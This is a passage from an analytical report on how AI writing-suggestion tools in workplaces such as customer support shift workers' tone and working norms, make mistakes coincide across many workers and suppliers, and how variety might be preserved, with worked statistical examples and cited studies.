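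Both effects were larger when AI had done more to change how the writer came across. But the AI-assisted paragraphs also seemed clearer and much more informative, so readers may have been responding to that rather than to a changed tone or stance. Similarly, in the workplace studies described earlier, customers wrote more positively and asked for a manager less often once agents had suggestions, but those agents also solved problems faster.

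### Whose values a workplace tool carries

Developers choose some of a model's values and publish them. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) introduces a new version of the company's description of how its models should behave. Under its five values, models should follow what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to choose for themselves, and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following relevant social and professional norms, which are close to what this section calls working norms.

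OpenAI also decides whose instructions take priority. It sets the outer limits, businesses that build on its models control their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within both. OpenAI said earlier in 2026 that it wants models to follow this order even when some people disagree with the result. In a support centre, the agent is the user, so the instructions of the company that built the tool normally take priority over the agent's.

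OpenAI has also chosen tone deliberately, making a warm and empathetic style the default in a 2025 version of its Model Spec. The new version drops much of the detailed advice on style, but the models may sound just as warm. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2026. It sets out how Claude should weigh instructions from Anthropic, businesses and users, and allows for further guidelines on subjects such as medical advice. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage from it under which Claude may decline a task without giving its reasons but should make clear that it isn't helping.

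Both documents are evidence of what developers intend, but Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution's ideals. They also deal mainly with how a model should treat its user. A model could be completely open with an agent and still draft an evasive letter to a customer at the agent's request. Other leanings may be unintended. Röttger and colleagues suspect that models make opinions sound more extreme because preference training rewards confident, well-informed answers, and readers tend to see confident writers as more extreme.

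An employer can add its own values through the hidden instructions that accompany each conversation. Jakesch and colleagues needed only a short instruction to make the suggestions favor one side. But when a participant argued strongly for the other side, the model continued that argument, so the researchers had to insert a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence.

Removing a leaning may be harder than adding one. Röttger and colleagues gave the models a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's position. The models made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme without the instruction and 6.2 points more extreme with it, a reduction that could be due to chance. An employer's instruction to a writing tool not to exaggerate may therefore not prevent it from doing so.

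Training chats can pass on values that no one has written down. For example, the makers of the tool in Alex's chat gave extra weight to top performers' chats. If those agents rarely passed a complaint to a supervisor, the model would rarely suggest it, even if no manager had decided that complaints should stay with agents. Measuring success by speed would strengthen that tendency, since handing over a case takes time.

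A company could find out where a leaning comes from by running the same test cases through the developer's original model, the fine-tuned version, and the fine-tuned version with the company's instructions. If the model suggests passing on 12% of complaints in the first test and 5% in the other two, the leaning comes from the chats used for fine-tuning.

### How small shifts add up

A simple calculation shows how much a leaning could change a workforce's behaviour:

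average change = exposure × adherence × (suggested position − own position)

Exposure is the share of cases in which the worker sees a suggestion. Multiplying it by adherence gives the share of cases in which the worker takes the suggested position. In the rest, the worker keeps their own.

In an invented example, three agents handle the same number of complaints. Without the tool, Ana passes 18% to a supervisor, Ben 10% and Carla 2%. The tool would pass on 5%. It makes a suggestion for 60% of complaints, and the agents send 40% of its suggestions, so they follow the tool on 24% of complaints. Ben's rate falls by 0.24 × (10 − 5), or 1.2 percentage points.

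| Agent | Complaints passed on, own judgment | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 18% | 14.9% |
| Ben | 10% | 8.8% |
| Carla | 2% | 2.7% |
| Average | 10% | 8.8% |

If the share of complaints that workers pass to a supervisor fell from 10% to 8.8%, no customer would notice, but a company that handles a million complaints a year would pass on 12,000 fewer. Whether that is good or bad depends on how many of those 12,000 needed a supervisor.

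The agents also become more alike. The gap between Ana and Carla shrinks from 16 points to about 12. This 24% fall equals the share of complaints on which the agents adopt the tool's position. If the tool passed on 10% of complaints instead of 5%, the gap would shrink just as much, but the average would stay at 10%, so a manager who watched only the average would see no change.

In the first experiment by Hohenstein and colleagues, tone rose by 0.026 points. If suggested replies made up 14% of the messages of people who had the buttons, that rise implies that each suggested reply was about 0.18 points more positive than the message it replaced.

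The formula overstates the change if workers mostly accept suggestions that match what they would have done anyway. If the agents send only 20% of the suggestions they disagree with, the average falls by 0.6 points instead of 1.2, even though overall adherence is still 40%, because the suggestions they agree with change nothing. The formula understates the change if suggestions also influence people who reject them, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues found.

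### Why the effect may be smaller at work

Employers have always set norms for their workers. Scripts in British call centres told operators when to show sympathy, and a tool that applies a company's refund policy does nothing new. But a manager or union representative can read a script and object to a line in it, whereas a model's leanings can reach customers without anyone writing them down. Those leanings can also change when the supplier updates the model, and many unrelated employers can receive the same ones. The argument that these tools are just another way for employers to set norms is stronger where the employer has tested the tool's choices against its own rules than where it has accepted the defaults.

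Workers also have better reasons than paid volunteers to overrule a suggestion, since they know the job and answer for mistakes. Röttger and colleagues' volunteers edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs, mostly lightly, and specific warnings about distortion didn't make them edit more. The San Diego physicians described earlier seem to have been more selective in the published examples, keeping a draft's pleasantries but rewriting its medical advice. If that is typical, tone will pass from a model to its users more easily than working norms will.

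Overruling a suggestion also does nothing about the ideas the model left out. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that people who wrote with an opinionated assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had determined which ideas they considered. A worker might agree with both suggested remedies and never think of a third.

Changes of opinion may fade. Jakesch and colleagues surveyed people soon after they wrote, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues also measured only short-term effects. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender bias in suggested text, cites earlier research in which brief exposure to counterexamples temporarily changed people's unconscious biases but rarely had a lasting effect. Support agents, however, see suggestions all day for months, which could strengthen the effect or lead them to ignore the tool. Even if their opinions revert, their messages can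 keep the altered tone for as long as the tool stays on.

### What a workforce study would need

A trial that compares customer service agents who have a suggestion tool with agents who don't can't separate the effect of the tool's values from the effects of faster typing and better information. A more useful trial would give every agent the same tool but randomly vary one preference in its suggestions. For half the agents, the tool could suggest involving a supervisor early in a dispute, and for the other half, only after an attempt to solve it has failed. The employer should already allow both approaches, so that the trial doesn't test bad advice on customers.

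The researchers would then need separate measures of the three effects. They could measure the effect on messages by counting how often agents in each group offered a supervisor. To measure agents' opinions, they would need to have agents answer test cases without suggestions before the trial, during it and several weeks after the tool returns to normal. They could measure customers' conduct by recording which customers accepted the remedy, complained again or cancelled. Specialists who don't know which suggestions an agent saw should decide which disputes needed a supervisor. Otherwise, the study could show that agents' norms had changed but not whether customers were better off.

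The trial would also have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a common rule of thumb sets the number of agents in each group at 16 divided by the square of the effect in standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.5 on messages, as large as the one Jakesch and colleagues found, would take about 64 agents in each group. Detecting an effect of 0.2 on opinions would take about 400, and more if agents copy their teammates.

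If the groups differed only while the suggestions were on screen, the tool would be changing what agents send but not what they think is right. If the agents still handled the test cases differently weeks after the suggestions stopped, they would have adopted the tool's norm as their own.

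## How shared suggestions make mistakes coincide

Workers can repeat the same mistake even when they word their messages differently, and identical messages can all be correct. Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days. If a thousand agents send "You can return it within 30 days", no customer is worse off. If a tool wrongly suggests 60 days, one agent may write "You have 60 days" and another "No rush, you've got about two months", and both customers may miss the deadline.

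Only the wrong deadline is an example of correlated failure, in which many people make the same mistake at the same time because they depend on the same source. Similarity scores can't reliably detect it, because a right answer and a wrong one that differ only in saying "30" or "60" could have almost identical embeddings. Researchers have to judge whether each reply is correct, then check whether different workers make errors on the same questions.

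### From one bad draft to many wrong messages

A bad suggestion can cause many identical mistakes only if many workers face the same question. Support agents' customers usually have different problems, but a software fault or a new tax rule can bring in hundreds of similar queries within hours. For the agents to make the same mistake, the tool must also give them the same false or incomplete answer. The problem might come from the model, the employer's hidden instructions or an outdated help page that the tool uses. The agents must then miss it, and later checks, such as a refund system that rejects late returns, must fail to stop it.

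Workers often miss such problems, as most of the primary care physicians described earlier did. In *Do as AI say*, physicians at every level of expertise often failed to reject inaccurate diagnostic advice, whether they believed it came from an AI system or a person.

People resist bad advice better when they have already made up their minds. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. People whose first answer was right kept it 80% of the time when an AI then gave them wrong advice. Workers who read an AI's draft before thinking about the question don't have a first answer to keep.

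People can make more mistakes when they use a model on a problem it handles badly. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom worked on a business case designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. According to Business Data Solutions' summary of the paper (2026), 84.5% of those without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that used GPT-4. The figures don't show whether consultants gave the same wrong answer. On tasks that suited the model, GPT-4 made consultants about 25% faster and clearly improved their work.

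### An example with 1,000 workers

Suppose n workers answer the same question and each makes an error with probability p. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between any two workers' errors. It is 0 if one worker's error says nothing about another's, and 1 if the two are always right or wrong together. The share of workers in error then varies from question to question, with

variance = p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

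With independent errors, ρ is 0 and the variance is just p(1 − p)/n. Dividing n by the term in square brackets therefore gives the number of independent workers whose share in error would vary as much as the actual group's:

effective number of independent judgments = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, traces this formula to the statistician Leslie Kish.

In an invented example, 1,000 workers answer the same question. Working alone, each has an independent 5% chance of answering incorrectly, so about 50 do. They then all receive the same draft, which has a 4% chance of being wrong. When the draft is right, everyone answers correctly. When it is wrong, each worker has a 40% chance of repeating the error and otherwise corrects it.

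A worker's error rate is now 0.04 × 0.4, or 0.016. Two workers both err with probability 0.04 × 0.4², or 0.0064, whereas independent errors at the same rate would coincide with probability 0.016², or 0.000256. The correlation is the difference between these two figures, divided by p(1 − p):

ρ = (0.0064 − 0.000256) / (0.016 × 0.984) = 0.39

| | Working alone | With the shared draft |
|---|---|---|
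| Average error rate | 5% | 1.6% |
| Average number of errors per question | 50 | 16 |
| Errors when the draft is wrong | – | about 400 |
| Standard deviation of the number of errors | 7 | 78 |
| Correlation (ρ) | 0 | 0.39 |
| Effective number of independent judgments | 1,000 | 2.6 |

The average falls by about two-thirds, to 16 errors per question, but typically one question in every 25 produces about 400 errors and the other 24 produce none.

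The effective number describes only how much the error rate varies. It doesn't mean that three workers could replace 1,000, or that the group's answers have become less accurate. It can't exceed 1/ρ, which here is about 2.6. Ten workers with the shared draft already have an effective number of 2.2, so adding another 990 makes little difference. Even a weak correlation keeps the effective number low. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a committee of 1,000 voters whose errors have a correlation of 0.1, and whose vote varies about as much as that of ten independent voters.

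The example favors the tool because it assumes that everyone benefits from a good draft. If instead 40% of workers send the draft whether it is right or wrong, and the other 60% ignore it and still err 5% of the time, a good draft leaves 30 errors and a bad one produces 430. The average is 46, barely below the original 50, yet each bad draft still causes hundreds of errors at once.

### Fewer mistakes on average, more at once

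Whether a lower average justifies these occasional bursts depends on how the harm grows with the number of errors. If every error does the same harm, only the average matters, and the shared draft is clearly better in the original example. But a company that can easily correct 50 mistakes may be unable to handle 400 on the same day.

Suppose an error costs $10 to fix, but each one beyond the first 100 on a question costs more because staff can't keep up. Unaided workers' errors cost about $500 per question. With the shared draft, errors would cost an average of $160 per question at $10 each, but 4% of questions produce about 300 errors beyond the first 100, which averages to 12 per question across all questions. The draft is still cheaper unless each of these extra errors costs more than about $38.

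Bursts also matter less over a longer period. If the company's workers face 1,000 such questions in a year, and bad drafts occur independently, the shared drafts lead to about 16,000 errors, with a standard deviation of about 2,500. Unaided workers make about 50,000, so even a bad year with the tool would produce fewer errors than a normal year without it. This comparison is no longer reliable if many drafts go wrong together, for instance because the supplier releases a faulty update.

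More accurate drafts make bursts rarer without making them smaller. If q is the chance that a draft is wrong and c is the share of workers who pass a wrong one on, the correlation in the example is

ρ = c(1 − q) / (1 − qc)

When q is small, ρ is close to c. Cutting the rate of bad drafts from 4% to 0.4% would reduce the average number of errors per question from 16 to 1.6. But ρ would rise slightly, to 0.40, and each bad draft would still cause about 400 errors. If workers came to trust the better tool so much that 70% passed its errors on, each bad draft would cause about 700.

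### Mistakes that unaided people share

The example also assumes that unaided workers err independently, which real people rarely do, partly because some questions are hard for everyone. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) examines data from thousands of people who labelled pictures, judged actors' emotions or forecast world events. Three people were all wrong about the same item 39 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent for the pictures, and 2.7 times as often for the emotions and forecasts.

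This makes the comparison more favorable to shared suggestions. If the 1,000 unaided workers' errors had a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation would be 69 errors per question, close to the 78 with the shared draft, and the unaided workers would still average three times as many errors. Scripts and stock replies could also spread mistakes before language models existed. An outdated paragraph in a company's library could mislead every customer who received it.

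A shared tool can even make people's mistakes coincide less. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, had 336 medical trainees at a Chinese hospital decide whether 30 lung scans showed cancer. One group of 84 worked without AI, and another saw the predictions of an AI that classified 25 of the scans correctly. Accuracy was 67.8% without AI and 75.5% with it. When a trainee without AI misread a scan, an average of 47 others in the group had misread it too, compared with 26 in the group with AI.

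The fall in errors explains only part of this drop. If errors had been spread evenly across the scans, the figures would have been about 27 and 20. The trainees apparently shared misconceptions that the AI helped to correct. On the five scans the AI got wrong, they followed it about a third of the time. Unaided trainees misread scans about as often overall, so it is unclear whether the AI caused those mistakes. The AI also gave trainees a probability and marked the suspicious area, whereas a draft gives workers a finished message to send.

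Whether people make the same mistakes also depends on what they share. In the forecasting data, people who had received the same training were no more likely to be wrong together than people with different training. Members of the same team, who could see one another's forecasts, were wrong together 15% more often than members of different teams. The teams may not have been assigned at random, so other similarities between members could explain the difference. A suggestion tool is more like the shared forecasts than the shared training, because it gives workers an answer to the specific case they are working on.

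### When competing firms share an algorithm

In some settings, sharing a more accurate source can make decisions worse even on average. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this for a simple model of hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, where "algorithmic monoculture" means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the applicants using its own evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or using an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Each firm then hires the highest-ranked person still available.

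Their theorem has two main conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, since that leaves stronger applicants available. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better by using, whatever the other firm does. Yet both firms would hire better people on average if neither used it.

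When two firms rank applicants with the same algorithm, they lose the benefit of a second, independent evaluation. The firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's next choice, even if the algorithm has overrated that person, whereas an independent evaluator might find a strong applicant whom the algorithm missed. This loss can outweigh the gain in accuracy if the algorithm is only slightly more accurate than people, but the firms are better off sharing it if it is much more accurate.

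The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. In one with three applicants, the total quality of the people hired is about 4% lower. In another with three firms, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking, sharing makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studies a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

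The theorem depends on rivalry between firms, which can't hire the same person. It doesn't transfer directly to most suggested messages, because two support agents can give the same correct answer to different customers, so the average error falls if every agent adopts a more accurate draft. The theorem is more relevant to recruiters at competing firms who accept suggested assessments of the same applicants.

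### Failing the same person repeatedly

A shared source can also concentrate errors on particular people. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measure this by dividing the rate at which every decision-maker fails the same person by the rate expected if their failures were independent. A result of 1 means failures coincide no more often than chance predicts.

In the example with 1,000 workers, a customer who asks two agents the same question gets two wrong answers 0.64% of the time when the agents share a draft. That is 25 times the 0.0256% expected if the agents made errors independently at the same average rate. Two unaided agents would both be wrong 0.25% of the time, so sharing a draft makes two wrong answers more likely even though each agent makes fewer than a third as many mistakes. If the first agent is wrong, the chance that the second is also wrong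 is 40% with the shared draft, compared with 5% without it.

Bommasani and colleagues tested how shared components affect this ratio by training simple prediction programs on German loan records and US census data. Programs trained on the same records usually made mistakes about the same people more often than programs trained on different records from the same source. The two groups of programs had nearly identical error rates, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

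The results were mixed for foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. In a test on celebrity photographs, programs that shared a foundation model failed the same people less often than programs trained from scratch.

The measure assumes that each person deals with every decision-maker, but a customer usually reaches only one agent. The measure matters most for people who seek second opinions, contact a company repeatedly, or deal with several companies that use the same supplier. Repeat contacts can be common, as they were at Alibaba.

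### Errors shared across suppliers

Companies that use different suppliers can still share mistakes, because different models often make the same ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. For 349 models on another set of questions, most with ten possible answers, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

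Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 models with independent errors. In a wider set of leading models, errors were about as correlated between models from different suppliers (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40).

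The leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of smaller open models, but more independent errors didn't guarantee better decisions. A majority vote among six leading and five smaller models was right 91.5% of the time, while the three leading models alone reached 93.3%.

These figures overstate how closely workers' mistakes would coincide, because workers catch some of the models' errors. Suppose two companies use different suppliers, whose drafts are each wrong 4% of the time with an error correlation of 0.56. If workers again pass on 40% of the errors, the error correlation is 0.22 (0.56 × 0.39) between two workers at different companies and 0.39 between two at the same company. Using separate suppliers reduces shared mistakes, but far less than it would if their models erred independently. Hossain and colleagues also tested a choice between two responses, and models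 may share fewer errors when they write open-ended messages.

There is little direct evidence that models' shared errors reach people's own judgments. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro then looked at 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus both before and after ChatGPT's release. People's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but this could be because they were moving towards the eventual outcomes.

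The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so the forecasters had little reason to copy them. A new support agent whose own answers would be worse than the tool's suggestions has a better reason to follow them.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés and found both drawbacks and benefits. When 20 firms used a varied set of models and each interviewed its top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants received no interviews. If the firms had chosen at random, only about 0.3% would have received none. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, however.

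In a version where each firm could hire only one person, the applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when all firms used the same model, because they had several offers to choose from. The firms hired the best applicants when they used the latest models, which shared more errors than randomly selected models but were individually more accurate.

### Real incidents and insurers' fears

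None of these studies documents a real incident in which many workers sent the same faulty suggestion under their own names. Well-known AI failures usually have no human sender. *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, from The Decoder, mentions a court order requiring Air Canada to honor a discount that its chatbot had invented, and a lawsuit by Wolf River Electric, an energy company, seeking at least $110 million from Google over false statements in an AI-generated search summary. The 2020 tool outage described earlier affected many agents at once, but they could see that the suggestions had stopped.

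A shared mistake in workers' messages could be harder to recognize because each message carries a different worker's name. The same error in 400 messages could look like carelessness by 400 people. An employer that doesn't keep the tool's suggestions would struggle to trace the errors to one source.

Insurers are already worried about losses that happen together. In the Tom's Hardware article *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a thousand losses at once from a fault in a model or supplier that many companies share. This is a warning, not evidence that such losses have happened, and insurers have a financial interest in limiting what they cover.

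Errors in suggested messages would also be awkward to insure against. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing for the law firm Slaughter and May, explain that an insurer may cover a professional's failure to notice a model's error but not a fault in the firm's own systems. If a firm's whole staff sends the same bad draft, the mistake could be described either way. It is also unclear whether the resulting losses would count as one claim, with a single limit, or as many.

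### When shared mistakes are easier to repair

A defender of these tools could reply that one shared mistake is easier to find and fix than many separate ones. Suppose a supervisor reads a random 1% of messages and recognizes every error. The supervisor will find a shared mistake after about 100 copies on average, and the company can then correct the draft and contact everyone who received it. If 50 messages each contain a different, unrelated mistake, the supervisor will usually find one or none, and finding one won't help correct the rest.

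This argument depends on someone catching the error before most of the copies go out. If the supervisor misses it 70% of the time, about as often as the physicians did, the average number of copies sent before it is caught rises from 100 to more than 300. If the copies go out over a month, finding the fault after 100 can still prevent most of the damage. But after a sudden software failure, hundreds of agents could send the same bad advice before the first customer complains.

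Some faults also attract few complaints. A customer who relied on the wrong deadline will eventually find out, but a patient whose doctor didn't mention an urgent symptom may never know anything was missing. Kleinberg and Raghavan likewise warn that monoculture can cause small losses for a long time without a shock to draw attention to them.

The harm must also be reversible. A shop can honor the 60-day deadline it wrongly promised, so discovering the mistake late costs the shop money but leaves the customer no worse off. Finding the fault quickly does not help a patient who has already been harmed because a doctor overlooked a blood clot.

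Finally, someone must be able to give a different answer. If every agent relies on the draft and supervisors check messages against the same tool, the mistake looks like agreement. As few as 50 agents working without the tool could reveal the mistake. In the example, two or three of them would get the question wrong, compared with about 20 of every 50 who saw the bad draft. But these agents would need a separate source of information, since an outdated help page would mislead them too.

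In the example, about 600 of the 1,000 workers notice the error. If each of them fixes only their own message and doesn't report the error, the tool will keep giving the same bad draft to everyone else.

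## How to keep variety and catch shared mistakes

Keeping useful variety in workers' writing and stopping shared mistakes from spreading are different aims, and a remedy for one can make the other harder. Suppose a tool that wrongly gives a 60-day return deadline starts phrasing its suggestions in 20 ways. Customers still get the wrong deadline, and a supervisor who searches for the faulty sentence now finds only one of the 20 versions.

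Researchers have tested most remedies for lost variety in experiments, but usually with paid online participants rather than employees. Most safeguards against shared mistakes come from other fields.

### A wider choice of suggestions

The simplest remedy is to show workers several different suggestions instead of one. Its effect depends partly on their order. Suppose a tool always lists the three openings from the earlier example in the same order, and 70% of workers take the first while the rest split evenly between the other two. The effective number of wordings is 1.87. If the tool shuffles the order for each worker, each opening appears in about a third of the messages and the number rises to about 3, even if 70% of workers still take whichever opening is listed first. Tests so far have mostly measured how varied the suggestions are, not whether workers who see several of them send more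 varied messages.

The suggestions must also differ from one another, but a model given the same request three times will often repeat the same answer. Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling, in which the software asks the model to write five replies at once and give each a probability. The request tells the model to sample the replies at random, either from the full range of possible replies or only from those with a probability below 10%. The software can then show the worker one or more of the five.

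Zhang and colleagues explain that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, but if asked for several jokes with their probabilities, it gives a typical spread of jokes. When they asked models directly to name a US state, the models kept answering California and Texas. But when they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for states with their probabilities, the probabilities closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of training text.

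Verbalized sampling brought variety in creative writing back to about two-thirds of the base model's level without reducing factual accuracy. It takes more computing, because the model writes five replies and the worker uses at most one. Asking the model for probabilities may add little. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, GPT-4o scored 90% for coverage on simple questions when asked for up to 50 answers in a plain list, and 84% with verbalized sampling. A small Llama model did about equally well with both.

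*Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) describes a program that steers a model away from its usual answers. The program has the model answer a request 12 times, finds the centre of the answers' embeddings and lists phrases they share. It then writes a new answer while penalizing those phrases and any words that a smaller model would also favour. Across 1,500 texts, variety in meaning rose by 85% to 167%, and the shared phrases became 43% to 95% less common. Past a certain strength, more steering made the answers drift further from the request without making them more original. In a test, 16 regular AI users rated the steered texts as more useful and coherent than ordinary ones.

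The penalty on stock phrases would be easy to add to a support tool. But it applies to each word in a phrase, so discouraging "happy to refund you" would also make "refund" rarer where it is needed. If every agent's tool penalizes the same phrase, the next most popular one may replace it, just as models asked for an unusual fruit converged on durian.

Newer methods train variety into the model itself. *PRISM* (2026) uses random noise inside the model to steer the same request towards different answers, and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses explicit markers. *PRISM* reports benefits for maths and code, which are very different from customer messages.

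### Suggestions in the worker's own style

A personal style profile is meant to keep each worker's suggestions close to that worker's own habits. In *PersonaMail*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built one for difficult emails. The writer states the email's purpose and answers questions such as how well they know the recipient and who has more power. The program then drafts the email and divides it into parts, such as the greeting and the justification, which the writer can adjust separately. When the writer changes a phrase and explains why, the program saves the edit and can offer it again in later emails.

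Sixteen people, mostly students or early in their careers, compared PersonaMail with Google's Gemini and Gmail. They rated PersonaMail's first drafts 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for Gemini's. Their first email with PersonaMail took about 18 minutes, compared with 15 with Gemini, but later ones took nine. Everyone used Gemini first and only once, and the later emails were on related subjects, so practice probably explains part of the time saved.

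Yao and colleagues didn't measure whether different people's emails stayed different. The program asks everyone similar questions and suggests ready-made answers, which could make their emails more alike. Saving each person's edits is a more promising way to keep variety. One person in an earlier stage of the research always replaced the opening "I hope this message finds you well" with a personal greeting, and the program could use a profile built from such edits to do the same.

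Telling a model to preserve the writer's voice only partly works. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), this instruction reduced the model's changes to emotional vocabulary and word length by about 55%, but reduced its changes to first-person pronouns and function words, such as "the" and "of", by only 10% to 15%. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) reports that personalized suggestions fitted better into a writer's draft, but that better quality and less effort were not the main benefits.

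A profile's effect also depends on whose writing it learns from. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* mathematically models assistants that learn partly from their own user and partly from everyone. Personalization can preserve lasting differences, but if the assistants learn only from everyone's pooled writing, they all receive the same feedback. A profile based on pooled writing would teach a house style, like the hospital drafting model described earlier. Even a profile based only on one agent's past replies doesn't prevent mistakes, and it could learn the agent's bad advice too.

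### Two assistants with different roles

In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) tested whether using a second assistant preserves variety. They recruited 419 people online and analysed the 247 who produced two usable essays. Some wrote alone, some received comments from either Claude or ChatGPT, and some received comments from both, with each assistant given a different role. In argumentative essays, for example, one assistant raised objections while the other checked logic and evidence.

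| Help with writing | Similarity of ideas between people | Gain in quality (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.735 | – |
| One assistant | 0.748 | +0.33 |
| Two assistants | 0.737 | +0.23 |

One assistant made people's ideas slightly more alike, and two did not. However, the difference between one assistant and two could be due to chance (p = 0.065). People with two assistants were also the most likely to feel overwhelmed or confused, which would be a serious drawback for an agent handling several chats at once.

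The experiment changed the number of assistants and their roles at the same time, so it can't show which mattered. Mixing suppliers is probably not enough by itself to keep ideas varied, because the people with one assistant were split between Claude and ChatGPT and their ideas still became more alike.

### Writing before seeing the suggestion

Fast suggestions can interrupt people before they have decided what to say. Participants in *Reactive Writers* described starting to form a sentence, seeing the AI's version and judging that instead of finishing their own. One participant typed faster to keep the suggestions from appearing.

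An employer could hold back the suggestion until the worker has written something. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to list arguments for health claims. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and half only after writing three ideas of their own. The second group produced more ideas, and those ideas overlapped less with the model's. Some of that difference comes from the study's design, because the second group wrote their first three ideas without seeing the model's. The range of each person's ideas didn't clearly differ between the groups, and Qin and colleagues didn't report whether different people's ideas were less alike. The second group took 711 seconds on average and the first took 575, but with only 30 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance.

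Delaying suggestions helps only if people use the time to think. *How Problematic Writer-AI Interactions (Rather than Problematic AI) Hinder Writers' Idea Generation* (2025) compared an autocomplete tool with an assistant that asked questions. Neither tool consistently helped or hindered writers. Writers came up with the fewest new ideas in sessions where most of the ideas came from the AI.

The story-writing experiment by Li and colleagues also shows where a person's contribution matters most. The variety score is 1 minus the average similarity between stories.

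| Who did what | Variety of final stories |
|---|---|
| AI did everything | 0.19 |
| A person only reviewed | 0.21 |
| A person only wrote the draft | 0.28 |
| A person only planned | 0.36 |
| A person only revised | 0.40 |
| People did everything | 0.53 |

Human revision added the most variety, but of the four sets of stories in which a human took one role, the human-revised ones were rated least creative. Stories planned by humans were rated about as creative as the all-AI stories. A customer service agent who types "refund, one apology, ask which card" before the tool drafts a reply is planning. An agent who asks the tool to make a finished draft warmer is reviewing, which would probably add little variety.

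Writing first may also help workers catch mistakes, because people who have already reached the right answer usually keep it when an AI gives wrong advice, as described earlier. Even a one-line note gives the worker something to compare with the AI's draft.

### Rewarding originality

In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) tested whether people keep more of their own wording when doing so can earn them money. In one trial, 200 online participants wrote short stories. In another, closer to office work, 400 wrote a sales pitch for a digital camera. In each trial, half the participants had an AI assistant. Half could earn a bonus for being among the most original, and the other half for meeting a quality standard.

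Among people who wrote the pitch with AI, the originality bonus made the texts more varied on six of seven embedding measures. The typical share of AI wording was 67% with that bonus and 87% with the quality bonus. The story trial had similar results, but they could be due to chance. In both trials, the originality bonus slightly lowered technical quality, and texts written with AI remained less varied than those written without it.

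Bonuses for speed often reward support agents for accepting suggestions. Employers could leave the time agents spend rewriting suggestions out of the speed target. This would be more sensible than paying agents to be original, since a customer with a payroll fault needs a working answer more than an unusual one.

### When only the wording changes

Some of these gains in variety are superficial. People in Jo and Raghavan's story trial edited the AI's wording until it was about as varied as that of unaided writers, but their stories remained more alike in structure and style. In Li and colleagues' all-AI stories, the variety score rose slightly with each revision, although the model mostly paraphrased and left the plot unchanged. Sourati and colleagues question whether the variety that such remedies add has the same social and cultural roots as human variety.

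Labelling the advice separately from the wording, as described earlier, would show when differently worded replies give the same advice. For example, five such replies might all tell the customer to call the bank. The varied wording may spare a returning customer from reading the same apology twice, but it doesn't provide a second opinion on what to do.

More varied advice isn't always better. A tool can safely vary the greetings it suggests, but it should vary the remedies only when more than one is acceptable.

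### Stopping a mistake before it spreads

Other fields have long dealt with single faults that reach many people. Their methods should also work for suggested wording, but there is almost no direct evidence that they do.

| Safeguard | Similar practice elsewhere | Evidence with suggested wording |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Fake weapons in airport X-ray images | One experiment measured how many errors physicians missed, but didn't test a routine programme |
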